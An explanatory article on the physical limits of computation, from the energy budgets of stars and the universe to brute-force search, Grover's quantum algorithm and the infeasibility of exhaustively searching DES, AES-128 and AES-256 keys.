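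The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10^26 watts. If a civilization captured all of it and rejected the heat at the temperature of the sky, about 2.7 kelvins, it could perform

3.8 × 10^26 watts ÷ 2.6 × 10^-23 joules = 1.5 × 10^49 erasures per second

or 4.6 × 10^56 a year, which is 2^188.

No machine can reach this limit, because an object at exactly the temperature of the sky gives off no net heat. Even at 3 kelvins, the radiator would have to be a sphere with a radius of nearly half a light-year. If it were made of film weighing only one gram per square meter, it would still have about 100 times the mass of all the planets combined. A radiator at 300 kelvins would allow 2^181 erasures a year with a radius only 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Made of the same film, it would have about 1% of the Moon's mass.

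A temperature of 30 kelvins is a reasonable compromise. The radiator would weigh about 1.4 times as much as the Earth, and the civilization would get only three and a half fewer doublings than at 2.7 kelvins. An engineer would probably choose 30 kelvins or warmer, since each further tenfold cooling would need 10,000 times the area to gain another three doublings.

The energy in the Sun's mass is much greater than what the Sun will ever radiate. Its mass of 2 × 10^30 kilograms is equivalent to 1.8 × 10^47 joules, enough for a total of 6.9 × 10^69 erasures, or 2^232, at 2.6 × 10^-23 joules each. The Sun would take about 15 trillion years to radiate that much energy at its present rate, but it will use up the hydrogen in its core in about five billion.

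To get more energy from the Sun's matter, a civilization would have to replace the star with a more efficient power source. According to Gurses, fusing hydrogen into helium releases 0.7% of the energy in its mass. Matter spiraling into a black hole releases 5.7% if the hole doesn't rotate and about 32% if it spins as fast as infalling matter can make it. Only the evaporation of black holes or the annihilation of matter with antimatter releases all of it. A civilization that used a spinning black hole would lose less than two of the 232 doublings.

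Memory is limited by mass instead of power. Gurses estimates that humanity stores about 10^23 bits, or 2^76, and that the Earth could store 1.4 × 10^50, or 2^167, with one bit in each atom. Writing all the bits the Earth could store once, using 10^16 watts at the Landauer limit for 2.7 kelvins, would take more than 11,000 years.

### Published estimates for a computer around a star

Dyson proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilization might surround its star with structures, now called a Dyson sphere, that catch all of its light. Robert Bradbury's "Matrioshka brain" is a Dyson sphere made of computers. It has several shells nested like Russian dolls, and each shell runs on the waste heat of the next one in.

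Bradbury estimated that such a computer could perform 10^42 operations per second, while the astronomer Jason Wright calculated about 10^47 for a Dyson sphere. Nearly all of this hundred-thousandfold difference comes from the energy per operation. Gurses traces Bradbury's figure to a power of 10^26 watts and an energy of 10^-16 joules per operation, which is Eric Drexler's estimate for a mechanical computer made of molecule-sized sliding rods. Wright used Landauer's limit, which is 35,000 times lower at 300 kelvins. He also used the Sun's actual output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which accounts for most of the remaining difference. The two estimates also use different units, because Bradbury counted instructions carried out by a whole processor and Wright counted erasures of single bits.

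In 1999 Anders Sandberg also assumed Landauer's limit, but calculated it at the temperature of each computer's radiators, so his result depended on the size of the radiators. Wright thought temperatures close to the sky's were impractical.

Wright later found that nesting the shells helps little if the computers already work at Landauer's limit. The number of bits they can erase depends on how much entropy leaves the outermost shell, which depends on the star's power and that shell's temperature. A single shell of the same size and temperature could erase as many bits. Extra shells help only when the computers are less efficient and waste energy that a cooler shell could still use.

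### Every star within reach

Nick Bostrom extended these estimates to other galaxies in *Superintelligence* (2014). Self-copying probes would travel from star to star and build Dyson spheres. The expansion of the universe limits how many stars they could reach, and the number depends on their speed. At half the speed of light they would reach about 6 × 10^18 stars, and at 99% of it about 2 × 10^20. Bostrom assumed 10^47 operations per second for each star and 10^18 seconds (about 30 billion years) of starlight:

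2 × 10^20 stars × 10^47 operations per second × 10^18 seconds = 2 × 10^85 operations

Bostrom gave the total as at least 10^85, or 2^282. The slower probes would lose about five doublings.

Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) describes the region we could still affect if we set off today at the speed of light. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, roughly a twentieth of those in the observable universe. Bostrom's fastest probes would reach nearly as far.

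Krauss and Starkman estimate that a civilization could bring home 3.5 × 10^67 joules of energy. At 2.7 kelvins, that would be enough for 1.3 × 10^90 erasures, or 2^299, which is 17 doublings more than Bostrom's figure. About seven of those doublings come from the lower temperature, since Bostrom's 10^47 operations per star correspond to computers near room temperature. Most of the rest come from energy, because Krauss and Starkman's machines convert all matter, including gas and dark matter, into radiation, while Bostrom's computers run on starlight.

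These totals are sums over enormous numbers of separate computers. Gurses describes a computer powered by a galaxy, using 10^36 watts and radiating at 3 kelvins, that could perform 3.5 × 10^58 erasures per second. Light would take about 50,000 years to cross it. While one part waited for a result from the other side, the whole machine would perform about 10^70 operations. Like Lloyd's laptop, it would therefore suit only problems that can be split into separate pieces.

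### Where the missing doublings go

The Sun's output for a year is enough for 2^188 erasures, while Krauss and Starkman's limit for the whole future is 2^399. The gap of 211 doublings has three parts. Using all the energy in the Sun's mass instead of one year's sunlight adds 44 doublings. Using the energy of every galaxy from which a civilization could bring it home, instead of one star, adds 67. Waiting until the surroundings have cooled from 2.7 kelvins to the temperature of the cosmic horizon adds the remaining 100.

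Heat therefore matters more than the size of the territory. To gain the most valuable 100 doublings, a civilization would have to wait more than a trillion years and then compute extremely slowly. At the more practical temperature of 10^-8 kelvins, Krauss and Starkman's energy limit would allow about 2^327 erasures.

Excluding the galaxies that no one can reach makes a smaller difference, removing only a little more than four doublings. Collecting energy from the rest and losing part of it on the way removes another six.

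If a civilization can't use dark matter, the total falls by a factor of between four and eight. Ordinary matter computes slowly, which lowers the cosmic total for the past but makes little difference to a civilization that erases bits. By Lloyd's estimate of 10^40 bit flips per second per kilogram, atoms with the mass of the Sun could flip about 2 × 10^70 bits per second, but the heat limit allows only 1.5 × 10^49 erasures per second on the Sun's power output.

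Errors could lower or raise these budgets, depending on the machine. A computer that dissipated 71 kT per operation, enough to make thermal errors extremely rare, would perform about 100 times fewer operations than Landauer's limit allows, a loss of nearly seven doublings. It could avoid most of this loss by switching slowly. A reversible computer with one random error in a million operations could take nearly 50,000 steps for each erasure, which adds about 15 doublings. The Sun's yearly output could then power roughly 2^204 reversible steps.

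### How long growth could last

The world's stock of AI chips is doubling about every nine months. If that doubling time is constant, everything computers have ever done adds up to about 13 months of work at the current rate. The annual rate is therefore close to the all-time total, so the same calculation works for yearly budgets and for budgets that a civilization can use only once. The table starts from the low count of 2^104 operations per year. Starting from 2^111 would shorten each time by about five years.

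| Budget | Operations | Power of two | Doublings from today | Years at nine months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's AI chips for a year | 2.5 × 10^31 | 2^104 | 0 | 0 |
| Data-center power for a year at 300 K | 6 × 10^38 | 2^129 | 25 | 19 |
| Humanity's energy supply for a year at 300 K | 2 × 10^41 | 2^137 | 33 | 25 |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs in a year, at 254 K | 1.6 × 10^45 | 2^150 | 46 | 35 |
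| The Sun's output for a year at 2.7 K | 4.6 × 10^56 | 2^188 | 84 | 63 |
| The Sun's whole mass at 2.7 K | 6.9 × 10^69 | 2^232 | 128 | 96 |
| Light of all reachable stars (Bostrom) | 10^85 | 2^282 | 178 | 134 |
| All collectible energy at 2.7 K | 1.3 × 10^90 | 2^299 | 195 | 146 |
| All collectible energy at the horizon's temperature | 1.35 × 10^120 | 2^399 | 295 | 221 |

Energy would stop this growth much sooner than the table suggests. Gurses cites research showing that computations per joule doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, but only about every 2.6 years since 2000. At the recent rate, efficiency improves 1.3-fold a year, so if computing grows 2.6-fold a year, its power use has to double every year. Data centers would then need humanity's entire energy supply in about seven years.

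Humanity's energy supply has grown slowly, increasing about sixfold since 1950, or doubling every 29 years. At that pace, it would take about 370 years to match the power the Earth absorbs from the Sun, and about 1,300 years to match the power the Sun gives off.

In 2004, Physics World's *Accelerating universe will limit technology* reported Krauss and Starkman's calculation that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, could continue for at most 600 years. Their limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits is 399 doublings above a single bit, which would take 599 years at 18 months each. The world has already completed about 104 of these doublings, so about 440 years would remain at the same pace. Physics World noted that people in the semiconductor industry expected the law to fail within a decade or two.

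The speed of light prevents a civilization from reaching the last rows of the table on that schedule. After a civilization has captured all of its own star's output, it can get more power only by converting the star's mass faster or by going to other stars. Its probes spread out in a sphere, so the number of stars within reach grows at most with the cube of the time. A century of travel at nearly the speed of light would bring them to roughly 15,000 stars, which is 14 doublings, while a century of growth at today's pace would require 133. The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars, or nearly 37 doublings. At today's pace, those doublings would take 27 years, but the far side of the galaxy is about 75,000 light-years away.

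## How large a search can be done by trying every possibility?

An exhaustive search tries every candidate until one works. If checking a candidate takes one elementary operation, a computer that can perform 2^n operations can check every n-bit candidate. Real checks take more, so the last column of the table is based on a thousand operations per check.

| Budget | Operations | Largest search at one operation per check | Largest search at a thousand per check |
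|---|---|---|---|
| Today's AI chips for a year | 2.5 × 10^31 | 104 bits | 94 bits |
| The Sun's output for a year at 2.7 K | 4.6 × 10^56 | 188 bits | 178 bits |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer for a year | 1.7 × 10^58 | 193 bits | 183 bits |
| The universe since the Big Bang | 10^120 | 399 bits | 389 bits |

A thousand times more computation adds only ten bits to the search, so a thousand universes could search 409 bits. A 450-bit search would take about 3 × 10^15 universes.

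### Transcomputational problems

Bremermann made an estimate of this kind forty years before Lloyd. Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, imagined a computer with the mass of the Earth that had been running for as long as the Earth has existed, which the paper put at up to ten billion years. At 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram, it could have processed

2 × 10^47 × 6 × 10^27 grams × 3 × 10^17 seconds ≈ 4 × 10^92 bits

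Bremermann rounded this up to 10^93 bits, or about 2^309. A problem is transcomputational if solving it means processing more bits than that. The choice of the Earth is arbitrary, but using all the matter in the universe instead would raise the exponent by only 90, to about 2^399.

Even small problems can exceed the limit. A grid of 17 by 17 squares, each black or white, has 2^289 possible patterns, which is under the limit, but an 18 by 18 grid has 2^324, which is over it. Testing every combination of inputs on a chip with 309 inputs would also be transcomputational. Bremermann's paper describes finding the best setting of 300 yes-or-no variables as impossible within the limit, but this example is slightly too small. There are 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible settings, and the Earth-sized computer would test them all in about 54 million years. With 309 variables, it would need nearly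 28 billion years.

A problem that is out of reach for brute force may still be solvable by a better method. The blog post *Transcomputational Problems* notes that testing whether a large number is prime by brute force is hopeless, but that much better methods exist. It also retells a story by Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, whose first program was meant to move a knight around a chessboard so that it visited every square. The program tried every move at every step, and Wozniak realized before running it that it would take about 10^25 years. Simple rules for choosing the next square find such a tour almost at once. For the same reason, Bremermann urged researchers to look "for refinements, for tricks, for every ingenuity that we can think of."

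### Three searches too large for the universe

A salesman wants the shortest round trip through 82 cities. The starting point doesn't matter, so there are 81 choices for the second city, 80 for the third, and so on. The product of these choices is 5.8 × 10^120. This counts each trip twice, once in each direction, so there are 2.9 × 10^120 different trips, or about 2^400. That is nearly three times the number of operations the universe could have performed. With 81 cities there would be 81 times fewer trips, which is within that limit.

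A protein is a chain of smaller units that folds into a particular shape. If each unit of a 300-unit chain can take three positions relative to its neighbor, the chain has 3^300 shapes, or about 10^143 (2^475). Checking them all would take the computing capacity of more than 10^23 universes. Real proteins often fold within seconds, so they can't be trying every shape, as the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in the 1960s.

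The third example is the board game Go. Each of the 361 points on the board is empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements. An arrangement is legal only if every connected group of stones of one color has an empty point next to it. About 1.2% of the arrangements are legal, which leaves 2.1 × 10^170 positions, or about 2^566.

These counts of candidates do not measure how hard a problem is. For example, *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) gives the exact number of legal Go positions, which has 171 digits, although listing them all would have been impossible. In 1994, hobbyists' programs that listed positions would have needed about a week for a 5 by 5 board and more than 10,000 times as long for a 6 by 6 board.

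Tromp and Farnebäck's program instead fills the board one point at a time and keeps track only of the border between the filled part and the rest. It records the color of each point on the border, which stones still lack an empty neighbor, and which of those connect to each other. Two partly filled boards with the same border can be completed in the same ways, so for each kind of border, the program stores only the number of partly filled boards that lead to it. The full-size board has at most 363 billion kinds of border, counting those that differ only by swapping black and white as one. Going through all 361 points therefore means updating fewer than 1.4 × 10^14 numbers, which a computing cluster can easily do.

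The size of a search also depends on what one counts. Bremermann cited an estimate of 10^120 sequences of moves in chess, but *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of positions at about 10^47, or 2^156. There are far fewer positions because many sequences lead to the same one, and chess programs keep a table of positions they have already examined to avoid searching them again. A year of sunlight would supply enough energy to step through all the positions several billion times.

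### When trying everything is unavoidable

Some tasks consist of going through every possibility, such as a program that has to count through every setting of its memory. A search may have to try every candidate when a failed check reveals nothing about the others. A three-digit combination lock that opens only on the right number can take up to 1,000 tries. If each dial clicked when it reached its correct digit, 30 tries would be enough, because a thief could solve the dials one at a time.

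A search that follows partial clues can also get stuck. Bremermann estimated that even if people had only 10,000 genes with two variants each, there would be about 10^3000 combinations, far too many to test. Evolution tests very few of them and keeps small changes that help. But suppose that two genes score one half when both are off, one when both are on, and zero when only one is on. If both start off, changing either one alone lowers the score, so the process never reaches the best combination. If an improvement requires changing half of all the genes at once, the number of combinations to try again grows exponentially with the number of genes.

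Computer scientists model a search without any clues as an unstructured search. The searcher can learn about the answer only by submitting candidates to a "black box", which returns yes if a candidate is right and no otherwise. With N candidates and one right answer, the search takes about N/2 checks on average.

Until the searcher tries the right answer, the box always returns no, so its responses give no reason to change the order of the search. Any method is therefore equivalent to going through a list in an order fixed in advance. If the right answer is equally likely to be any of the N candidates, it is equally likely to be at any position on that list, so finding it takes (N + 1)/2 checks on average. Choosing candidates at random only randomizes the order of the list, so it doesn't lower the average. If there may be no right answer, confirming that there is none takes all N checks.

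A search finds the answer after trying half the possibilities on average, so the 2^399 operations available in the universe would be enough for an average 400-bit search, at one operation per possibility.

A black box is an idealization, since real problems come with a description of how to check an answer. People can study that description to find shortcuts, and very effective ones exist for planning routes and playing Go.

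### Grover's algorithm

A quantum computer can run the black box on a superposition of all N candidates at once. If it then reads its qubits, it gets a random candidate, which is right with a probability of only 1/N. In 1996 Lov Grover, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, published *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, which shifts the weight onto the right answer before the computer reads anything:

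1. The computer gives every candidate the same weight, 1/√N. The probability of reading a candidate is the square of its weight, so the probabilities add up to 1.
2. It runs the check on all the candidates together, in a way that flips the sign of the right answer's weight. This leaves the probabilities as they were, because a number and its negative have the same square.
3. It reflects every weight around the average, so that a weight w becomes 2a − w, where a is the average of all the weights.
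4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 about (π/4)√N times and then reads the qubits.

With four candidates, the weights start at 1/2. Step 2 changes the right answer's weight to −1/2, which lowers the average to 1/4. Step 3 turns each 1/2 into 0 and the −1/2 into 1, so the computer reads the right answer with certainty after a single check. With a million candidates, the weights start at 0.001, and the first round raises the right answer's weight to about 0.003 and barely changes the others.

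The number of rounds the algorithm needs follows from geometry. The wrong answers always have equal weights, so two numbers describe the whole state, and one can draw it as an arrow of length 1 on a sheet of paper. An arrow pointing straight up represents a state with all its weight on the correct answer, and an arrow pointing right represents one with its weight spread evenly over the wrong answers. The starting arrow points right, tilted up by a small angle θ whose sine is 1/√N.

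Step 2 flips the arrow across the horizontal line, so it now points θ below it. Step 3 flips it across the line of the starting arrow. It was 2θ below that line, so it ends up 2θ above it, at an angle of 3θ. Every later round also turns the arrow by 2θ, because two reflections in a row make a rotation by twice the angle between their lines. To point straight up, the arrow has to turn through a right angle, or π/2. For large N, θ is close to 1/√N, so the number of rounds is

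(π/2) ÷ (2/√N) = (π/4)√N

Searching a million candidates takes about 785 rounds, compared with an average of 500,000 checks for a classical computer. The quantum computer has to stop at the right time, because the arrow keeps turning. After 1,570 rounds it points to the left, and the chance of reading the right answer is almost zero again. Zalka noted in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* that stopping early takes fewer rounds on average, since the last few rounds raise the chance of success very little. After 583 rounds the chance is already about 84%. A computer that stops there, tests the result and starts over if it is wrong needs about 690 rounds on average, 12% fewer than 785.

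Each round also takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary check, because the computer has to run the check backward, using Bennett's method, to clear the intermediate results. If those results remained, they would keep the weights from adding and canceling properly.

### Why no quantum algorithm does better

The proof that √N is the limit came before Grover's algorithm, according to *An information-theoretic analysis of Grover's algorithm*. In *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) compared two runs of the same quantum program. The black box returns no for every candidate in the first run, and yes only for one candidate, y, in the second. The program can find y only if the two runs end in clearly different states.

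Both runs start in the same state. The two boxes give the same answer for every candidate except y, so only the part of the state that checks y can make the runs differ. The rest of the program can't increase the difference, because quantum operations preserve the distance between two states.

The program has no information about which candidate is right, so it can't favor y. In the first run, the probabilities for all N candidates add up to at most 1, so a typical candidate has a probability of at most about 1/N and a weight of at most about 1/√N. A check can at most flip the sign of that weight, which moves the state by at most about 2/√N. After T checks, the two runs are therefore at most about 2T/√N apart. A measurement can't reliably distinguish them until they are about 1 apart, so T has to be at least on the order of √N.

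A quantum computer gains an advantage because the weight on the right answer grows in proportion to the number of checks, and the probability of finding that answer is the square of the weight. After k checks among N candidates, a classical search has succeeded with probability k/N, while a quantum search reaches about 4k²/N as long as k is much smaller than √N. With a million candidates and 100 checks, the probability is 0.01% for the classical search and about 4% for the quantum search.

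By this argument, a search that is certain to succeed needs at least about 0.71√N checks, and Grover's algorithm uses 0.79√N. Zalka closed the gap by showing that two runs of a program must separate along an arc rather than a straight line, and that Grover's algorithm follows this arc exactly. For any number of checks up to about (π/4)√N, no quantum program has a better chance of finding the answer than Grover's algorithm.

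The result holds only for searches in which the program can do nothing except check candidates. Bennett and colleagues emphasized that it doesn't rule out fast quantum methods that exploit a problem's structure.

### Many quantum computers at once

A thousand classical computers finish a search a thousand times faster than one, because each can take a thousandth of the candidates. Quantum computers gain less from splitting a search this way. Each of S machines searches N/S of the N candidates in (π/4)√(N/S) rounds, so the search is only √S times faster. With a trillion candidates, one machine needs about 785,000 rounds. A hundred machines need about 78,500 rounds each, so they finish ten times faster but do ten times as much work in total.

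Zalka proved that there is no better way to share the work, even if the machines exchange quantum states. The earlier argument still applies, except that S black boxes can now check y in each round. This raises the largest possible distance between the two runs from 2T/√N to 2T√S/√N, so S machines can cut the number of rounds by a factor of at most √S. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm* (2026) still improves on the simple split by combining ordinary Grover search with a method for finding only part of the answer, but the gain becomes negligible in large searches.

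Poor parallelization is also why Grover's algorithm threatens encryption keys less than its square-root speedup suggests. In a fixed time, a thousand times as many quantum computers can search keys only about ten bits longer, the same gain as with classical machines. Making one quantum computer a thousand times faster, or running it a thousand times longer, adds about twenty bits.

Today's quantum computers are also slow. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) concludes that Grover's algorithm is unlikely to be of practical use any time soon, because the faster clock speeds of classical computers cancel its advantage on any search that is feasible now. Suppose a quantum computer runs 10,000 rounds per second and a classical one makes a trillion checks per second. Both would take around three and a half hours on a search of about 54 bits, and the quantum computer would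 be faster on anything larger. Against a million of those classical computers, it would be faster only on searches that take it more than about 390 years.

### A quantum computer the size of the universe

If a single quantum computer could perform all 10^120 operations one after another, and each round of the search took one operation, it could search about 1.6 × 10^240 candidates, or 798 bits. But each operation could last only 4 × 10^-103 seconds, far less than the Planck time, the shortest time that most physicists consider meaningful.

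The universe would therefore have to split the search among many machines. S machines that each run T rounds can search

N = (16/π²) × S × T²

candidates. Since S × T is the total number of rounds, N is about 1.6 times the total multiplied by T. A machine that had completed one round every Planck time since the Big Bang would have run 8 × 10^60 rounds. With a total of 10^120, this allows a search of about 1.3 × 10^181 candidates, or 602 bits.

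An unstructured search of a little over 600 bits would therefore be too large for a quantum computer made of all the matter in the universe. This figure is approximate, but a total a thousand times larger would raise it by only ten bits. If each check took a thousand operations, the figure would fall by twenty bits, because each machine would also complete fewer rounds.

Matter that stayed as atoms could search far fewer possibilities. At Lloyd's rate of 10^15 operations per second for each bit, and a total of about 2 × 10^109 operations, the limit for a quantum search is about 472 bits, compared with 363 for a classical search by the same atoms. The quantum search could cover every round trip through the 82 cities, but it would fall just short of the protein's 475 bits and far short of the 566 bits of Go positions.

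These estimates assume that the computer generates its candidates as it goes. If the items are stored in matter, like records in an archive, the computer also has to reach them. In *Quantum Search of Spatial Regions*, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis pointed out that the holographic bound requires a region storing n bits to have a radius at least proportional to √n. Light takes a time proportional to √n to cross such a region, so searching a physical archive takes at least on the order of √n steps, for a reason unrelated to Grover's algorithm. Ordinary archives would take longer to cross, because only black holes can pack information that densely.

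## Can a secret key be found by trying every one?

A symmetric cipher uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. The most widely used one is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001. AES encrypts a message in 128-bit blocks, using a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

An attacker who knows one block of the original message can look for the key by encrypting that block under every possible key until the result matches the intercepted ciphertext (the scrambled message). Attackers often know a block because many files and messages begin in a standard way. With AES-128, a wrong key can also match by chance. In *Implementing Grover oracles for quantum key search on AES and LowMC*, Jaques, Naehrig and colleagues (2019) calculated that the right key is the only match just 37% of the time with one block,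 but almost always with two.

Trying every key is the best attack on a cipher only if its structure allows no shortcut. Nobody has found a shortcut for full AES that saves a meaningful amount of work.

### From DES to AES-256

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US standard before AES, has 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tested about 90 billion keys per second. It found a DES key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the 7.2 × 10^16 possible keys.

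The Bitcoin network is a useful modern comparison because its computers also make guesses and check them. They compute hashes, which are short scrambled summaries of data, until one meets a target. According to Ars Technica's *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine* (2026), all the Bitcoin mining in the world would take about nine billion years to try the 2^128 keys of AES-128. This implies about 1.2 × 10^21, or 2^70, guesses per second. Bitcoin chips can only compute hashes, so they couldn't test AES keys, but an attacker could build special chips for AES on a similar scale.

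The search can also be measured by the energy it uses. NIST estimated that a classical search for an AES-128 key takes 2^143 logic gates. Kotukh (2026), in *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation*, divides this by the number of keys to get 2^15 (about 33,000) gates per key tested. A high-performance logic gate from 2023 uses 6.5 × 10^-16 joules per switch, so testing one key takes about 2 × 10^-11 joules. The table uses this figure for every key length.

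| Key length | Possible keys | Time at the Bitcoin network's speed | Energy with 2023 logic gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits (DES) | 7.2 × 10^16 | 60 microseconds | 1.5 × 10^6 J |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 17 minutes | 2.6 × 10^13 J |
| 112 bits | 5.2 × 10^33 | 140,000 years | 1.1 × 10^23 J |
| 128 bits (AES-128) | 3.4 × 10^38 | 9 billion years | 7.2 × 10^27 J |
| 256 bits (AES-256) | 1.2 × 10^77 | 3 × 10^48 years | 2.5 × 10^66 J |

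Trying every DES key would use less than half a kilowatt-hour. Trying every AES-128 key would use as much energy as humanity consumes in 12 million years, or as the Sun gives off in 19 seconds. Hardware on the scale of the Bitcoin network could try every 95-bit key within a year. AES-128 keys are 33 bits longer, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

Volunteers in the distributed.net project have used ordinary computers to search for a 72-bit key for another cipher, RC5. Coding Horror's *brute force key attacks are for dummies* reported that they were testing keys 88 times faster than ten years earlier and still had 1,040 years to go. At the Bitcoin network's speed, the whole search would take four seconds. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier warned against 80-bit keys decades ago, and in *Applied Cryptography* (1996) he told designers to insist on at least 112 bits.

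### Boiling lakes

Most people have no feeling for the difference between 90 bits and 128, so *Universal security* (Lenstra, Kleinjung and Thomé, 2013) expresses key lengths as the amount of water that the energy needed to break them could boil. The idea came from a talk Thomé gave in 2010 about a record calculation that broke a 768-bit key for the public-key system RSA. The calculation used about half a million kilowatt-hours, enough to bring two Olympic swimming pools from 20 °C to a boil. *Universal security* rates it as equal to a 66-bit search, so one pool corresponds to 65 bits, and each doubling of the water adds a bit.

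On this scale, an 80-bit search takes as much energy as boiling a day's rain over the Netherlands. A 90-bit search would boil Lake Geneva, and a 114-bit search would boil all the water on Earth. Trying every AES-128 key would take enough energy to boil the Earth's water about 16,000 times. A year of the Sun's total output would be enough for a 140-bit search, and the mass-energy of the observable universe would be enough for a 256-bit search, a level called "universal security."

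These equivalents depend on the hardware of the time. Their starting point implies about 2.4 × 10^-8 joules per test, roughly a thousand times more than special-purpose chips with 2023 logic gates would use. With such chips, the attacker would need only enough energy to boil the Earth's water about 15 times.

### Schneier's argument from thermodynamics

In *Applied Cryptography*, Schneier tried to set a limit that no improvement in hardware could overcome. He reprinted the argument in *The Doghouse* (Schneier, 2009) in response to a company advertising a 49,152-bit key.

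The argument starts from the claim that recording a bit takes at least kT of energy. At 3.2 kelvins, Schneier's figure for the temperature of space, that is 4.4 × 10^-23 joules. The Sun gives off 1.21 × 10^34 joules in a year, enough for 2.7 × 10^56 bit changes, so an ideal computer could run a 187-bit counter through all its values. The Sun's entire output for 32 years could power a 192-bit counter. A typical supernova releases about 10^44 joules, not counting neutrinos, and could power a 219-bit counter. No energy would be left in any of these cases to test the keys.

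Schneier concluded that nobody could search for a 256-bit key by brute force until computers "are built from something other than matter and occupy something other than space." He said the numbers were the maximums that thermodynamics allows, whatever technology the computer uses. When readers questioned details, he said he would welcome updated physics.

Correcting the constants hardly changes the result. Space is at 2.7 kelvins, and the minimum for erasing a bit is kT ln 2, not kT, which makes it 2.6 × 10^-23 joules. Erasing one bit for each of the 2^256 keys therefore takes

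1.16 × 10^77 × 2.6 × 10^-23 joules ≈ 3 × 10^54 joules

Supplying this would require converting the entire mass of about 17 million Suns into energy. The figure assumes a counter that changes only one bit per step, which is possible with a Gray code, an ordering in which neighboring values differ in one bit. An ordinary binary counter changes nearly two bits per step on average, which would double the figure.

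The more serious mistake is to assume that thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for counting through the keys. Landauer's principle sets a minimum for erasing information, and a counter doesn't need to erase any, because each value determines the one before it. Testing a key doesn't require erasure either, because a reversible computer can undo each failed test and clear its memory.

In April 1996 a reader of the cypherpunks mailing list calculated that a 256-bit search would take the energy of 509,485,193 supernovas, and asked whether there was any theoretical way around the argument. (This figure matches Schneier's constants if the neutrinos are included.) The reply, *Re: key bit lengths* (1996), named reversible computing as one alternative. Goldberg (2001), in *Re: septillion operations per second*, called Schneier's explanation incorrect for the same reason.

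### Which assumption protects a 256-bit key?

The energy needed to try 2^256 keys depends greatly on the assumptions about the computer. In the table, one Sun is the energy equivalent of the Sun's whole mass.

| Assumption | Energy lost in trying 2^256 keys |
|---|---|
| Logic gates of 2023 | 1.4 × 10^19 Suns |
| One bit erased per key at room temperature | 1.9 billion Suns |
| One bit erased per key at 2.7 K | 17 million Suns |
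| One bit erased per key at 10^-8 K, after waiting hundreds of billions of years | 0.06 Suns |
| Reversible computer at 2.7 K with one error in 10^15 steps | 0.06 Suns |
| Perfect reversible computer | No minimum |

The last two rows show that Schneier's conclusion depends on erasure, but reversibility helps only if the machine is extremely reliable. If a test takes about 2^16 reversible steps, including those that undo it, a machine with one error in a million steps has to erase about 1.4 bits per key to correct its errors, which is more than the single bit Schneier counted. With one error in 10^15 steps, it erases only a few billionths of a bit per key.

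A perfect reversible computer would still have to obey the speed limit. Trying every key within a year, at one operation per key, takes 3.7 × 10^69 operations per second. At Lloyd's maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second per kilogram, the computer would need a mass of about 7 × 10^18 kilograms, roughly a ten-thousandth of the Moon's. At 2^16 operations per key, it would need the mass of about six Moons. A computer made of atoms would be much slower, so even at one operation per key it would need nearly a fifth of the Sun's mass.

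Nobody knows how to build anything like these machines. In practice, the limits of real hardware protect a 256-bit key, and the margin is so large that no plausible improvement would remove it. Schneier's advice was sound, but thermodynamics alone doesn't prove it.

### Could the whole universe try 2^256 keys?

Physics would allow a computer made of the entire universe to try every 256-bit key, contrary to a popular, stronger version of the argument. The universe could have performed up to 2^399 operations since the Big Bang, or 2^143 (about 10^43) for each key. Even if all matter had stayed in the form of atoms, the total would be about 2^363. When the boiling-water paper came up on a cryptography mailing list in 2013, Jerry Leichter estimated that fundamental limits allow about 2^315 bit flips (quoted in grarpamp, 2013, *Universal security measures for crypto primitives*).

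On the computers that Lenstra and colleagues considered, a 256-bit search would have used roughly all the mass-energy in the universe. With 2023 logic gates, it would use about 7% of the energy that Krauss and Starkman estimated a civilization could ever collect and bring home.

A classical computer cannot try every key once keys reach about 400 bits. Estimates of how many operations the universe could have performed so far range from 2^396 to 2^406, and testing a key realistically takes many operations, which lowers the limit by about 15 bits. A civilization could keep computing into the future, but a reversible machine that made one error per million steps would run out of energy after about 2^415 operations. To try every 512-bit key, it would have to make fewer than about one error in 10^36 steps.

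A quantum computer made of all the matter in the universe could try every key of up to about 600 bits, so a key would have to be slightly longer than that to withstand it too. There is no practical reason to use a key that long. Schneier called a 49,152-bit key "just plain stupid," since a 256-bit key already rules out exhaustive search and a longer one doesn't fix a cipher's other weaknesses.

### Grover's algorithm against AES

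Grover's algorithm would find an AES-128 key in about 1.4 × 10^19 rounds, a little under 2^64, so people often say a quantum computer halves the length of a key. At the Bitcoin network's speed, 2^64 steps would take a small fraction of a second.

But each round is a large computation. The quantum computer has to encrypt the known blocks under a superposition of keys, compare the results with the ciphertext and undo the encryption. Jaques and colleagues wrote out the full circuits. For AES-128 with two known blocks, a round has about 2,800 layers of gates, and each layer has to finish before the next can start. The whole search takes 3,329 qubits and about 2^83 gates, in about 2^75 layers. At one microsecond per layer, it would last 1.3 billion years. For AES-256, the search takes about 2^148 gates.

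An earlier estimate that Grover's algorithm would need about 2^86 gates to find an AES-128 key made the attack look easier than it is. Jaques (2024) pointed out in a talk that the Bitcoin network could compute 2^86 hashes in 36 hours, so a reader might reasonably conclude that AES-128 was in danger. But Bitcoin's chips work at the same time, while most of the gates in Grover's algorithm have to wait for earlier ones.

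An attacker with quantum computers who can't wait a billion years has to split the search among many machines, which increases the total work. NIST therefore judges quantum attacks under limits on depth, the number of gates run one after another. Its three suggested limits correspond to roughly a year, a decade and a millennium of computing, each at a very different gate speed.

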